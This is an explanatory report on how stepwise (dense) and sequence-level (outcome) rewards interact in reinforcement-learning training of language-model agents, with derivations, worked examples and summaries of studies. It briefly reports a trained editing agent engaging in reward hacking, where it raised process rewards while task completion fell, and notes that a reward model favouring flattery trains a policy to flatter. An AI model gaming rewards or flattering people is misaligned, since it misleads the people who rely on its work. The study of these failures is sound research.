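# Stepwise and sequence-level rewards in reinforcement learning: why stepwise rewards dominate early training

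## What are stepwise and sequence-level rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its output and making high-scoring output more likely. When the output is a sequence, such as a chain of reasoning or a series of actions, the designer also has to decide where along the sequence to give scores. For example, an agent, here a language model that can use tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, might make ten tool calls before answering a question. A program scores each call for format (whether it parses), relevance (whether it bears on the question) and validity (whether it runs without an error). A checker then compares the agent's answer with the correct one and gives a single score for whether the agent solved the task.

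A thirty-step attempt can receive thirty-one scores. Thirty are stepwise rewards, one for each step. The last is a sequence-level reward, which scores the finished sequence. The literature also calls stepwise rewards "dense rewards" or "process rewards", and calls a sequence-level reward an "outcome reward" because it depends on the final result. Studies differ in what they count as a step: a token (a word or word fragment generated by a language model), a line of reasoning, a tool call, or a whole turn of an interaction.

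Some working systems combine stepwise rewards with a reward for the final outcome. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MT-GRPO that gives a small reward when a tool call is well formed and runs, and another when the retrieved text contains the correct answer. Visual-ARFT, a method for agents that handle images, scores format, tool use and code quality at each step. Stepwise rewards are usually added to speed up training. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), dense rewards can accelerate training by guiding exploration but can also introduce bias, while sparse rewards are easier to define but give a weaker signal. This report examines whether the many stepwise rewards outweigh the single outcome reward when training adds them together.

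### From scores to updates

The policy is the model being trained, written as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the next action $a_t$ given the context so far, $s_t$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. A rollout is one complete sequence sampled from the policy, which in the example consists of ten calls with their results and one answer. The return is the sum of the rewards in a rollout. Training aims to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$, the average return over all the rollouts the policy might produce. The policy gradient is the change in the parameters that raises this average fastest.

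Nobody can differentiate through a search engine or an answer checker, so the gradient has to come from samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the standard derivation. If $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of a rollout $\tau$, the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns the gradient of the average return into an average that rollouts can estimate. The log-probability of a rollout then splits into a sum over its steps, and the terms that describe the environment drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. With a single reward $R$ at the end of $T$ steps, the result is the REINFORCE gradient, which goes back to Williams in 1992:

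$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the parameter change that makes the action at step $t$ more likely. The formula multiplies all of these terms by the same number, $R$. If the agent solves the task and $R = 1$, all ten calls become more likely, including any that contributed nothing. If it fails and $R = 0$, this rollout doesn't change the parameters.

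With a reward $r_t$ at every step the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k .$$

The weight $G_t$ is the reward-to-go: each step gets credit only for the rewards that follow it, its own included. Leaving out the earlier rewards is legitimate for a simple reason. When the agent chooses its seventh call, the scores of the first six are already fixed. Call their sum $C$. Averaged over the possible seventh calls, the contribution of $C$ to the gradient is

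$$C \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = C\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = C\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 ,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Dropping past rewards therefore changes the noise in the estimate and leaves its average alone. (Many formulas also discount later rewards. Language-model training usually does not, since every response ends after finitely many tokens.)

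The two gradients use the same formula with different inputs. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write an outcome reward as an $r_t$ that is zero everywhere except at the last token, and a process reward as an $r_t$ that is non-zero at the end of each reasoning step. $G_t$ equals the final score at every position under an outcome reward, but varies along the sequence under a process reward.

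Suppose the ten-call agent receives both rewards, weighted equally. If every call passes two of its three checks and the agent solves the task, which earns one more point, the first call carries a weight of $10 \times 2 + 1 = 21$ and the tenth a weight of $2 + 1 = 3$. If the agent passes the same checks but fails the task, the weights are 20 and 2. The outcome adds one point to every call's weight, while the stepwise total shrinks from 20 at the first call to 2 at the tenth. These figures don't directly show how much each reward influences training, because practical methods first subtract whatever comparable rollouts have in common.

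A tool call is a string of tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so every token in the fourth call has the same weight, $G_4$. The policy did not generate the text that a tool returns, so implementations mask that text out of the gradient.

### Advantages, and groups that teach nothing

The argument that removes past rewards also permits subtracting a baseline, any number that does not depend on the action. A good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. The natural choice is the average return from the current position, and the difference between what an action brings and that average is the advantage:

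$$A(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t] .$$

The advantage is positive for actions that do better than the policy averages from the same point, and negative for those that do worse. It sets the size and sign of the update, so an action with a return of 20 gets no reinforcement if the policy already averages 20 from that point.

Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with the critic. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

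$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same $\hat{A}_i$. The full method also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy, which does not matter for the arithmetic. With four rollouts and a score of 1 for a solved task, it runs as follows.

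| Rewards of the four rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the deviations from the mean are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each of the three failures. The mean of their squares is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433, and dividing each deviation by it gives the advantages. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, 0.5 here, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.) A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and the failures split a negative total of the same size.

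The last two rows matter most. When all rewards are identical, the numerator and denominator are both zero. Implementations add a small constant to $\sigma$ or skip the group, as Shen and colleagues explain, and either way the advantages are zero. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that such a group "produces no update". If training includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, that penalty still applies, but the reward doesn't indicate which rollout was better. This is true whether all four rollouts succeed or all four fail. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. However, if four failures differ in a format score that counts towards the total reward, the group does produce an update, based on format.

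GRPO in this form can't use a reward that varies within a rollout, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that process supervision needs a different implementation. *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores of the whole group together, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, which is again reward-to-go. Suppose one two-step rollout has scores 1 and 1, and another has 0 and 0. The pooled mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the normalised scores are +1 and −1. Tokens in the better rollout receive +2 in the first step and +1 in the second, while those in the worse rollout receive −2 and −1.

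Newer agent training often keeps the outcome separate and adds a stepwise term to it. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, train a video-editing agent with

$$A_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\, A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}},$$

in which the process term compares the score of turn $t$ with the scores of the same turn in the other rollouts. Later turns' process scores do not enter, so a turn gets no process credit for what it makes possible afterwards. The weight $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two kinds of reward.

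### When a reward arrives and what it measures

Discussions of dense rewards tend to conflate two design choices. The first is timing, or whether a reward arrives at every step or once at the end. The second is the number of reward dimensions, which are the qualities scored separately. The ten-call agent has both stepwise timing and several dimensions, which makes it realistic but hard to interpret as an experiment.

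Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) treat reward density and type of feedback as separate choices in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, where rewards are fine-grained "in two respects". For long answers to questions, they trained three reward models: one scores each part of a sentence for relevance, one scores each sentence for factual accuracy, and one scores only the whole answer, for completeness. A weighted sum combines the scores, a step known as scalarisation. Shen and colleagues likewise list reward density and multi-objective reward under separate headings, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates the granularity of a reward from its meaning.

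| Reward | When it arrives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Format check on each tool call | Every step | One quality |
| Format check on the whole transcript | End | One quality |
| Process reward model | Every step | Usually one, such as whether the step is correct |
| Unit tests on a finished program | End | One: whether the code works |
| Human preference score | End | One number that blends many qualities |
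| Three reward models of Wu and colleagues | Two during the answer, one at the end | Three qualities |

A process reward model (PRM) scores the intermediate steps of a solution. Unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as it should, are run at the end only by convention. If an agent ran them after every edit, the same check could serve as a stepwise reward. The human preference score is harder to classify. A rater who prefers one answer to another may have weighed accuracy, tone and length, but the reward model trained on such choices returns one number, which standard practice attaches to the last token. The score counts as a single dimension because training doesn't use separate scores for those qualities.

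The timing of a reward and what it measures can be varied separately. In an experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues scored only toxicity, either once for the whole text or after each sentence by how much that sentence had changed the toxicity of the text so far. The sentence scores add up to the whole-text score, apart from a constant, so the two rewards differ in little but timing. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) instead varies what is measured, testing rewards for format, syntax, static checking, similarity and execution, first one at a time and then in combination.

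Some rewards score each step but combine the scores into one number per rollout, which makes them sequence-level. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a study of tool use, a call with the right name but wrong parameters gets about a third of a point for validity, and a well-structured call that fails to run gets about two thirds. The method then averages these scores over all calls. *RODS* (2026), also on tool use, converts error codes for each turn into one format score, so a single markup error in ten turns leaves a score of 0.9. *AdaReasoner* (2026) multiplies the format checks of all turns together and multiplies the rest of the reward by the result, so the same error reduces the reward for the entire rollout to zero. When the basic GRPO formula uses a single reward per rollout, the malformed call gets exactly the same advantage as the nine well-formed ones.

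A plain format score given at the end is also a sequence-level reward, even though a model can soon learn to satisfy it. Of the thirty systems whose rewards Li and colleagues tabulate, nineteen combine a format score with an outcome score, and most of the work they survey assesses both at the final step. *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, uses a typical set-up in which the same output receives a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3.

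This matters because much of the evidence about early training comes from such set-ups. They can show that an easy reward rises faster than a hard one, but not that it rises faster because it is given at every step.

### Three statements inside one claim

The claim that stepwise rewards dominate early training contains three statements:

1. Stepwise rewards improve first, before the sequence-level reward does.
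2. They supply most of the update in the early part of training.
3. They can hold back the sequence-level goal, so that the policy reaches it later than it otherwise would, or never.

A separate training curve for each reward is enough to show which one saturates first, meaning that it nears its maximum and provides little further training signal. *Synthesize and Reward* reports that in its pilot runs, validity "saturates well before" the model reliably picks the right tools. This observation covers only the order in which the two improve, and the method averages the validity score over the rollout.

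A reward curve can't show which reward drives the update. A reward may climb quickly because a small change in behaviour satisfies it, even if it contributes only modestly to the update. It may also climb as a by-product, since an agent that is learning to solve tasks will write fewer calls that crash. To find out what drives the update, researchers have to split it into the parts that come from each reward and measure them with any normalisation the method applies.

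The third is about cause and needs a comparison run without the stepwise reward, which Zhao and colleagues include. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model for 50 updates on four kinds of film-trailer editing, with the process weight $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5. During training, the process rewards kept rising while task completion and outcome scores fell. The paper treats this as reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. On three of the four tasks, the final model scored below one trained on the outcome alone. On the fourth, which takes by far the most turns, it scored higher, 0.239 against 0.201. The stepwise reward therefore hurt on three tasks and helped on one at the same weight, and a falling outcome curve alone would not have shown which it did.

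The sequence-level reward can also rise while the quality of individual steps falls. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports training on the coding task DeepCoder-MT with only the sequence-level reward, while tracking the quality of individual steps. The sequence-level reward rose by 0.331 and the average step score fell by 0.097. Competition between the two rewards can't explain this divergence, because the training used no stepwise reward.

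## Why is the stepwise signal stronger at the start?

It is easiest to separate each reward's contribution to an update in a task small enough to solve on paper. Suppose a sequence has $T$ steps, and the policy gets step $t$ right with probability $p_t$, independently of the other steps. Each step has one adjustable number, $z_t$, which sets this probability through the sigmoid function, $p_t = 1/(1+e^{-z_t})$. The stepwise reward is one point for each right step. The sequence-level reward is one point if all $T$ steps are right and zero otherwise.

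The expected stepwise total is the sum of the $p_t$, and the expected sequence-level reward is their product. The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$. If all steps start with the same probability $p$, the gradients for any one step are therefore

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_t}\sum_j p_j = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_t}\prod_j p_j = p^{T-1}\cdot p(1-p) = p^{T}(1-p).$$

The ratio of the stepwise signal to the sequence-level signal is $1/p^{T-1}$, where $p^{T-1}$ is the probability that all the other steps are right. Getting step four right adds a point to the stepwise total whatever happens elsewhere, but it changes the sequence-level reward only when all the other steps are right too. With ten steps, the numbers are as follows.

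| $p$ | Average right steps | Full success | Stepwise gradient | Sequence-level gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 512 |
| 0.77 | 7.7 | 7.3% | 0.18 | 0.017 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | 0.09 | 0.035 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 0.0099 | 0.0090 | 1.1 |

If training adds the two rewards with equal weight, the stepwise reward supplies 99.8% of the expected update at $p = 0.5$, 72% at 0.9 and 52% at 0.99. The stepwise gradient is largest at $p = 0.5$, where the sequence-level gradient is close to zero. The sequence-level gradient peaks at $p = T/(T+1)$, about 0.91 here, when about nine steps in ten are already right.

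Even with exact gradients, a policy trained on the sequence-level reward alone takes about 43 times as long to go from $p = 0.5$ to $p = 0.9$ as one trained on the stepwise reward alone at the same small learning rate. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 takes about 70% of the sequence-level policy's time.

These ratios depend on the scale of the rewards. Many systems average the step scores, which divides the stepwise gradient by ten. The ratio at $p = 0.5$ is then 51, and the sequence-level gradient overtakes the stepwise one where $p^9 = 0.1$, at $p \approx 0.77$, when the policy completes about one sequence in thirteen. Extra reward dimensions increase the ratio. If a format score, a relevance score and a validity score all depend on the same choice, each adds $p(1-p)$ to the stepwise gradient. Without averaging, this triples the ratio at the start to 1,536.

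The factor of 512 comes from partial credit. The stepwise reward scores six correct steps higher than five, while the sequence-level reward gives both the same score. The timing of the rewards has no effect. If the designer gave the total of the ten step scores at the end, the expected reward would be the same function of the $z_t$, with the same gradient.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, reach a similar conclusion in a different model, which they also solve exactly. Their agent chooses a series of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending close to a target. Learning time grows exponentially with the initial distance from the target and with the number of spatial dimensions, both of which make the agent less likely to hit the target. It does not grow with the number of time steps. A late reward only adds a phase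 in which the agent straightens its path after learning to reach the target. This result depends on two features of their setup. Only the sum of the movements determines where the agent ends, so one step can make up for another, and the starting conditions are chosen to keep the spread of endpoints the same for any number of steps. In the ten-step example, adding steps does slow learning, because each extra step makes success rarer.

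### Most early groups contain no success

The gradients above are averages over every rollout the policy could produce, but GRPO estimates them from a small group. At $p = 0.5$ a rollout succeeds with probability $1/1024$, so a group of eight contains at least one success with probability $1 - (1023/1024)^8$, about 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of groups, all eight rollouts fail and the sequence-level reward contributes nothing to the gradient. The stepwise reward contributes nothing when all eight rollouts have the same number of right steps, which happens in only about one group in 50,000.

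Even in the rare group with a success, most of the update comes from the stepwise reward if training adds the two rewards together before computing the update. The successful rollout gets ten steps right while the others average five, so the stepwise reward puts it five points ahead, and the sequence-level reward adds one more.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens the sequence-level signal slightly. If training normalises the sequence-level reward separately, a single success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$. The average sequence-level update grows by about the same factor, which is small compared with the ratio of 512. Kaddour (2026) shows in *Target Policy Optimization* that, in the limit of very large groups, GRPO gives a prompt with success probability $q$ a weight of $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. This weight shrinks more slowly than $q$ but still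 goes to zero as successes become rare.

Kaddour also ran an experiment that closely resembles the ten-step example. A small transformer has to output a string of ten binary tokens in reverse order, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. With a reward for each correct token, GRPO reduced the share of wrong tokens to 1% after 904 updates. With a single reward for an exact match, the model still got 50.4% of whole sequences wrong after 2,000 episodes. Shorter strings had lower error, with 14.5% of sequences wrong at seven tokens. The per-token and exact-match versions also measured error differently, and the first compared eight candidates for each next token while the second compared eight whole rollouts. The trend with length is cleaner evidence because those runs share a reward and an algorithm.

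GRPO learned something from the exact-match reward because each batch held 100 prompts. A batch's 800 random attempts contain 0.8 successes on average, and what the model learns from one prompt carries over to the rest. The update rule also affected how much the model learned from these rare successes. Kaddour's method, which computes a target distribution over the sampled rollouts and fits the policy to it, reached 7.4% error on ten tokens with the same reward and number of rollouts.

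Failed rollouts often contain correct steps that a stepwise reward can credit. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) examined 3,000 incorrect solutions from language models training on mathematics. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the solution. An outcome reward gives all of these solutions the same score. For a simplified tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, the paper proves that learning from the outcome alone requires roughly on the order of $2^H/H$ samples, where $H$ is the depth of the tree. If correct openings also earn reward, a number of samples proportional to $H$ is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

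### A reward has to vary to teach anything

The ten-step example is a special case of a theorem by Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. Take a prompt $x$, and let $V(x)$ be the average reward of the model's outputs for it and $\sigma(x)$ the standard deviation. For rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3},$$

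where $L$ is the length of the output in tokens and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's raw token scores can respond to a change in its parameters. When the reward barely varies across the outputs the model is likely to produce, the expected gradient is close to zero.

With the average reward $V$ subtracted as a baseline, the gradient is the average of $(r - V)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. If nearly every output earns a reward close to $V$, then $r - V$ is usually close to zero, and the exceptions are too rare to raise the average much. This is true whatever the value of $V$, so a prompt on which every answer earns 0.4 gives no more signal than one on which every answer fails.

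The theorem gives an upper bound on the gradient, which can be much smaller in practice. At $p = 0.5$, the sequence-level reward in the ten-step example has a standard deviation of about 0.03, but its gradient shrinks in proportion to the success rate, which is roughly the square of that standard deviation, or about 0.001. The same reasoning explains why the stepwise gradient fades as $p$ approaches 1, since the number of correct steps stops varying.

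Learning on such prompts can be slow even when the model doesn't need to sample a good answer to learn from it. Razin and colleagues showed this with classification tasks that have few possible outputs, which let them compute the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then they rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not among those the model had learned. On those examples, reinforcement learning with the exact gradient failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the correct labels succeeded quickly.

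*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves the same point for long sequences. Its example is a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions in each and a reward only at the far end. If the policy picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the exact gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ for long enough chains. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the curvature of the reward get little help either.

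Razin and colleagues also found the problem in ordinary language tasks. In three of the seven datasets of GRUE, a benchmark for reinforcement learning on text, many prompts had rewards that were low on average and barely varied. On one of these datasets, NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed its average reward, compared with 0.05 for supervised training. The models, GPT-2 and T5-base, are small and old, and the correlations alone do not establish a cause, but the exact-gradient experiments make a causal link much more plausible.

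Raising the learning rate did not solve the problem in experiments by Razin and colleagues. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.10 with the default settings, and every higher learning rate they tried gave a lower reward. The experiments already used Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients automatically. But Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so the gradients from prompts whose reward barely varies remain small relative to the others. Similarly, when two rewards are added together, a larger step scales the stepwise and sequence-level parts equally, so their ratio stays the same. After a short phase of supervised training, reinforcement learning reached 0.54. The supervised phase gives the model some probability of producing good answers, so the reward starts to vary.

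*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, applies the idea to learned reward models. It proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one if the accurate model gives the policy's outputs nearly identical scores. Experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters support this result. At the start of training, a sequence-level success check often gives outputs nearly identical scores too, so it may measure exactly what the designer wants and still give the policy almost no signal to learn from.

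### Noise is a separate problem

When success is rare, the small size of the sequence-level gradient matters more because a few rollouts are not enough to measure it accurately. In the ten-step example at $p = 0.5$, a single rollout's estimate of this gradient for one step is 0.5 in one case out of 1,024 and zero in the rest. The estimate has a mean of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.016, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $1/32$.

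That figure is the square root of the success rate. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that the signal-to-noise ratio cannot exceed this square root for any pass-or-fail reward. For $n$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) shows that the ratio scales as $p^{n/2}$. Averaging over $N$ rollouts multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{N}$, so the policy needs about a thousand rollouts per update before the signal is as large as the noise. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when only one rollout in a group succeeds, everything the update contains about success comes from that rollout. Its irrelevant choices are not averaged out, so they get reinforced along with the useful ones.

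Per-step rewards make it possible to reduce noise in a way that a single final reward does not. Write $x_k = 1$ if step $k$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the parameter $z_t$, the term $\nabla \log \pi$ is simply $x_t - p$. Crediting each step with the whole return gives the first estimate below, and reward-to-go gives the second:

$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{T} x_k\Big)(x_t - p), \qquad \Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T} x_k\Big)(x_t - p).$$

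Both average $p(1-p)$. The first also contains the scores of steps before $t$, which here add only noise. For ten steps at $p = 0.5$, the variances of the single-rollout estimates, added over all the steps, are:

| Credit for step $t$ | No baseline | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole return | 68.1 | 5.6 |
| Reward-to-go | 26.9 | 2.8 |
| The step's own score | 0.6 | 0 |

With a baseline, reward-to-go halves the variance at any length. The variance in the last row is even lower, but crediting each step with just its own score is valid here only because the steps are independent. In a real task, an early tool call can affect whether later ones succeed, and an estimate that ignored later rewards would miss that effect.

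*AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) corrects an earlier statement that treating each token as a separate action raises the variance. It lowers the variance when rewards are given per token. With a single final reward, the variance doesn't change because the token-level and sequence-level estimates are the same.

How much reward-to-go reduces variance depends on discounting. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) cites proofs that the variance of reward-to-go does not depend on the length of the task, while the variance of the whole-return estimate grows polynomially with it. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) derives upper bounds with the same pattern. Its bound for reward-to-go levels off because discounting shrinks distant rewards. If the ten-step example is made longer without discounting, both variances keep growing, and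 the variance of reward-to-go is smaller only by a constant factor of two or three. This is consistent with the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes reward-to-go as a first improvement that leaves the main variance problem unsolved, since future returns can still be large and noisy.

Reward-to-go is sometimes noisier than the whole return, however. Suppose a task randomly adds a point early on and always removes that point later. The gain and loss cancel in the whole return, but the reward-to-go from the middle of the task includes only the loss. A baseline that accounts for the current context removes this extra noise, but a plain group average may not.

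When training adds the two rewards, the stepwise reward supplies nearly all of the early update and most of its noise. At the first of the ten steps, the stepwise estimate has a standard deviation of 0.75 even with reward-to-go and a baseline, while the sequence-level reward contributes only 0.0005. It would take about 2.4 million rollouts to average the noise down to the size of that contribution, compared with about a thousand if the sequence-level reward were used alone.

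### Where the example stops applying

The stepwise reward's early dominance does no harm in the ten-step task, because raising any $z_t$ raises both rewards, and both reach their maximum when every step is right. By raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9, the stepwise reward makes the sequence-level gradient about 70 times larger, so a policy trained on the sum of the two rewards reaches full success far sooner than one trained on the sequence-level reward alone. Early dominance can do harm when the rewards favour different behaviour or when progress on one sets back the other, but neither happens in this task.

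Independence is a strong assumption, because one mistake in a proof or a program can make every later step worthless. Suppose the stepwise reward counts only the correct steps before the first error. The gradient for step $t$ is then $p^t - p^{T+1}$. At $p = 0.5$, this is about a thousand times the sequence-level gradient for the first step, and equal to it for the tenth and last. The reward therefore becomes sparser along the sequence, until it is as sparse as an outcome reward. Kaddour compared the two kinds of stepwise reward on four variants of the token task. GRPO reached 1% error on all four when the reward counted every correct token, but on none within the same budget when it counted only those before the first mistake.

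Steps also differ in difficulty. In general, the ratio of the stepwise gradient to the sequence-level gradient for step $t$ is one divided by the probability that all the other steps are right, so it doesn't depend on the difficulty of step $t$ itself. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 5% of the time, the full sequence succeeds only 4.6% of the time. Yet the stepwise gradient is only 1.1 times the sequence-level one for the hard step, compared with about 22 times for each easy step. The sequence-level gradient is therefore concentrated on the hard step, which a ratio averaged over all the steps would hide.

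Most language models already do better than random guessing when training starts. A policy that begins at $p = 0.9$ completes 35% of its sequences, and about 97% of its groups of eight contain both a success and a failure. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video generators to solve puzzles using only a success reward and found the same dependence on the starting point. The reward was sufficient for mazes, which the model already solved fairly often, but it gave little useful signal on Sokoban and FlowFree, two harder puzzles where the initial success rate was close to zero.

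Frequent success can also make the sequence-level reward identical across a group of attempts. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) sampled groups of eight search queries from an untrained query-rewriting model and scored the same queries with several rewards. A pass-or-fail reward varied within only 6.5% of groups, compared with 41% to 45% for graded rewards. All eight queries failed in only about 18% of groups. If the 6.5% and 18% figures describe similar samples, all eight queries succeeded in roughly three quarters of groups.

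## When does a stepwise reward change the goal?

In the ten-step task, the same policy maximises both rewards, so the stepwise reward affects only how fast training reaches it. Other stepwise rewards change which policy is optimal. Suppose a tool-using agent earns one point for each valid call and one point for solving the task. A policy that makes three valid calls per task and solves 60% of tasks has an expected return of 3.6, while one that makes ten valid calls per task and solves 20% has an expected return of 10.2. Training on the sum favours the ten-call policy, even with exact gradients or unlimited samples.

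Stepwise rewards preserve the goal when their sum over each rollout equals the sequence-level reward, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Redistribution meets this condition because it spreads the finished sequence's score over the steps. A newly added stepwise reward can change that ranking because its total can be high when the sequence-level reward is low.

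Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, redistribute the score of a reward model trained on human preferences. Besides scoring the finished answer, RED takes the model's score after every token and pays each token the change:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. When these rewards are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is the score of the full answer minus the score of the bare prompt. In the paper's example, a user asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the opening word "Yes" earns the largest share of the reward.

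Redistribution also preserves the flaws of the original score. If the reward model overrates flattering answers, RED still trains the policy to flatter. An unchanged goal doesn't guarantee faster learning either. On a question-answering task, RED beat ordinary training on the undivided score with three language models of seven or eight billion parameters, but dividing the score according to the reward model's attention weights did worse than leaving it undivided.

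### Potential-based shaping

Researchers had worked out a general condition long before language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner. Choose any function $\Phi$, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the reward

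$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay and equals 1 when there is no discounting. For example, if the potential is the negative of the distance to a goal, the agent receives a reward for moving closer and a penalty for moving away.

To see why the best policy doesn't change, take a sequence that passes through the states $s_1, \dots, s_{T+1}$ and add up the extra rewards:

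$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

The sum telescopes because the step that enters an intermediate state adds its potential and the step that leaves it subtracts the same amount. If the potential of every final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains, which is the same for all policies because the policy has made no choice yet at $s_1$. Starting the sum at any later state $s$ leaves $-\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action available there, so all comparisons between actions stay the same. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace a similar result back to Porteus in 1975 and add that a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

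The condition on final states is easy to overlook, but a final potential that varies between sequences acts as a new sequence-level reward. Suppose that $\Phi$ counts the right steps so far in the ten-step task. If the potential keeps its final count, the potential differences give one point for each right step, which is exactly the stepwise reward of the previous section. If the potential instead drops to zero at the end, the last difference cancels all the earlier points, and the stepwise rewards for every sequence add up to zero.

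Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, any other form of added reward may change the best policy. It doesn't always do so. The ordinary count of right steps is not of the safe form, but it leaves the best policy of the ten-step task unchanged. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, so a designer who uses such a reward has to rely on knowledge of the task.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

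In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting rewards while heading towards the goal and losing nothing while heading away.

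Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a short track. The bicycle starts four moves from the goal. It loses one point for every move along the track and earns 100 for the final move into the goal. The table compares a three-point bonus for each forward move along the track with a potential that rises by three points per position.

| Reward | Forward move | Backward move | One move forward and back | Direct ride to the goal |
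|---|---|---|---|---|
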